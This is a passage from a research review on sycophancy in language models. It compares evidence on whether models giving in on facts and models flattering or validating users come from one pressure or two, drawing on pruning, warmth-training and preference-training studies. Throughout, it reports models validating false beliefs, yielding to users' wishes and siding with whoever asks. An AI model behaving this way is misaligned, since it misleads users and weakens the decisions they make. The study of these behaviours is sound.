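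Praise differs from decision support, however, since telling the woman that she is brilliant doesn't endorse her lease. The researchers also produced the praise by adding compliments to answers about arithmetic and simple facts, which may have made praise unusually easy to separate. Their result doesn't rule out some overlap, since earlier researchers had turned "sycophancy" up and down as a single behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples can overlap with the directions for several distinct behaviors and so shift them all together.

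*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, which are a little closer to decisions. The researchers trained detectors on one type and tested them on the other. The two types had similar internal patterns in some models and more distinct ones in others, so whether they are one pressure or two may depend on the model. The form of social pressure can also matter. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery and pressure to agree with a group shifted activations along different directions.

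### When an outside source outranks the user

The one-aim view assumes that models give in on facts to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested that assumption in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They propose that a model often gives in because it treats the user's statement as evidence and weighs it too heavily.

Each test added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer to an exam question that the model had answered correctly. The endorsement came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. Four commercial models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family, followed the apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. The higher a source's stated accuracy, the more likely they were to accept its answer. When the user and a more trustworthy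 source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

An unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend. To test whether this was for the user's benefit, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instruction, the researchers also gave them a choice in which the number of points depended on whether the user would see the reply.

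These results suggest that models give in on facts partly for non-social reasons, but a second set fits the one-aim view better. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also answered users who expressed only a wish, for example by saying they would be pleased to hear a particular option. A wish is not evidence about the right answer, yet Llama followed it 57.7% of the time, about as often as it gave in to ordinary statements of belief or doubt (57.4%). Qwen followed wishes more often than such statements (73.6% versus 51.3%).

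An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut Llama's rate of following the user's wishes to 4.3%. But when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, the same instruction reduced the rate only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Qwen showed the same contrast less sharply. Factual agreement in these models therefore seems to have a social part, which an instruction can largely remove, and a part that responds to apparent reasons, which is harder to remove.

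Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible. For each weight w in the two open models, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic answers would become without it:

pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. From the model's several billion weights, the researchers excluded those that seemed important for ordinary tasks and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. When users disputed its answers, Llama then gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, while its performance on general tasks stayed close to the original.

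Both models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, 39% of the weights for Llama and 30% for Qwen were the same as before. A comparable selection based on plain factual recall shared 1% or less with the original. The mechanism behind factual capitulation therefore overlaps with one that models need to learn from good evidence.

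It overlaps much less, if at all, with the mechanisms behind social sycophancy. After pruning, the average *ELEPHANT* score on open-ended questions fell only from 93.7% to 92.7% for Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% for Qwen. A change can be hard to detect in scores so close to the maximum. But moral judgments had more room to improve, and the share that models reversed under pressure still fell only from 33% to 28% for Llama and from 54% to 52% for Qwen. This is the best evidence so far that factual agreement can change without a change in the support models give on personal matters, though it comes from two small models and does not include plans as a separate category.

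### The dispute over warmth training

Training a model to be friendlier needn't teach it anything about facts, so if it makes the model agree with more falsehoods, that would favor the one-aim view. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses and compared them with the originals. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their performance suffered most when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute that warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

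Comparing a warm model with its original measures the whole effect of the extra training, but can't by itself separate the effect of the warm tone from the training's other effects. For example, fine-tuning on any set of conversations can make a model worse at tasks those conversations don't cover.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control for this. They trained three models on 15,870 public conversations with ChatGPT, once with the original answers and once with the answers rewritten to be warm. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the rewriting. Each cell below gives the model's score before this training, after training on the original answers, and after training on the warm answers, in that order. Higher is better.

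| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 74% → 65% / 65% | 82% → 73% / 76% | 73% → 70% / 71% |
| Factual recall | 66% → 64% / 60% | 54% → 49% / 45% | 49% → 35% / 44% |
| Answers that don't side with the user | 3.7% → 4.2% / 3.6% | 6.4% → 4.1% / 4.4% | 4.3% → 2.1% / 3.0% |

Training without a change of tone reduced truthfulness as much as warm training did, or slightly more. Warmth worsened factual recall in two models and improved it in the third. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning alone can cause losses that could be mistaken for effects of warmth.

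It is much weaker evidence about sycophancy. The original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time on this test, so warm training had little room to increase it. In the bottom row, the warm and unchanged versions always differ by less than one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 900 test questions. The researchers also used their own larger set of conversations and models of about 8 billion parameters, so their experiment differs from the original by more than the added control.

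Some of their other results suggest that warmth itself can reduce accuracy. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm, without any fine-tuning, lowered its factual recall from 73.2% to 62.0%. But the same instruction raised Llama's score on mathematics problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to reason in steps. In one small reinforcement learning run, a reward for empathy reduced factual recall and honesty and slightly increased sycophancy.

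The evidence that training a model to be warm also makes it agree more on facts is therefore suggestive, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a large effect wouldn't prove that one aim produces both. Friendly people on the internet may correct each other less often, in which case a model trained to sound friendly would pick up both habits from the same examples. The dispute is also about errors and false beliefs, so it leaves open whether training for warmth makes a model endorse more plans.

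### Correcting one form at a time

Cheng and colleagues tried to correct different forms of social sycophancy separately. They fine-tuned Llama 8B with direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers in which only one showed the behavior. For validation, the better answer was the one that matched how people had replied to the same message, so it validated the user only if they had. They built similar sets for indirect answers and for accepting the user's framing.

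The table shows how much more often the model showed each behavior than people did on everyday advice. Zero means the model matched the human rate, and a negative number means it was below that rate. The "before" column uses the full set of questions and the other columns use a held-out part, so small differences mean little.

| Percentage points above the human rate | Before | Trained against validation | Trained against indirectness | Trained against accepted framing |
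|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | +59 | −12 | +6 | +53 |
| Answers indirectly | +73 | +36 | −4 | +67 |
| Accepts the user's framing | +30 | +27 | +18 | +32 |

Training against either validation or indirectness reduced both. The one-aim view predicts this spillover, at least for these two aspects of manner. Training against accepted framing barely reduced it, and training against indirectness reduced it more. A model can probably learn from examples to drop phrases such as "it's completely understandable", but to question a premise it has to work out which premise is doubtful.

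The measure closest to decision support is whether a model tells both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault. Before training, Llama 8B did so in 68% of cases. The version trained against indirectness did so in 75%, even though it had become far less validating and more direct. A model can therefore lose much of its flattering manner and still side with whoever is asking. The other versions mostly failed to give the one-word verdict the test required, so their scores aren't informative.

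Instructions were less selective. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them apply the instruction to nearly every message or to hardly any. On everyday advice, GPT-4o accepted users' framing 58 percentage points less often than people did. Since people accepted it about 60% of the time, GPT-4o must have challenged almost everyone, including users whose account of the problem was sound, and an assistant like that would probably find fault with the nurse's contract too.

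Corrections aimed at facts have had mixed effects on personal questions. Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Llama that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful. On everyday advice, the 8B version validated users almost as much as before, but the 70B version went from validating them 56 points more than people did to 18 points more. Neither became much better at questioning the user's framing. In the updating study, the instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut Llama's rate of overly positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3%, but its *ELEPHANT* score on open-ended questions rose slightly. A penalty for agreeing with false claims, like the one derived earlier, would apply to a plan only if the plan contained a false claim.

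### A verdict on each premise

The first premise holds, because an answer can agree with a user's factual claims without supporting their decision, or the reverse, and models that resist false claims can still strongly affirm users on personal matters. This is a good reason to measure both, but it doesn't refute the one-aim view, since the difference could come from how easily raters can check an answer.

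The second premise is plausible but only partly supported. A rater who knows the truth has fewer reasons to reward a false claim, but often has no equivalent knowledge about a plan. However, raters may reward both agreement with a false claim and support for a plan out of courtesy, and the experiment by Rathje and colleagues separates facts from validation rather than claims from decisions.

The third premise is true of agreement and praise, and probably of factual capitulation and social sycophancy in the two small models that Shapira and colleagues pruned. It has not been tested for decision support in the strict sense. The strongest point against a single aim is that models often give in on facts for reasons that have little to do with the user, though some models also respond when a user only expresses a wish.

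The fourth premise is too strong. Correcting one problem sometimes reduces the other, especially when both are aspects of manner and in larger models, but in other cases it has almost no effect. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that a developer can't assume correcting one problem has corrected the other. Overall, the evidence favors two partly overlapping pressures over a single aim, and concern for the user's feelings is most likely what they share.
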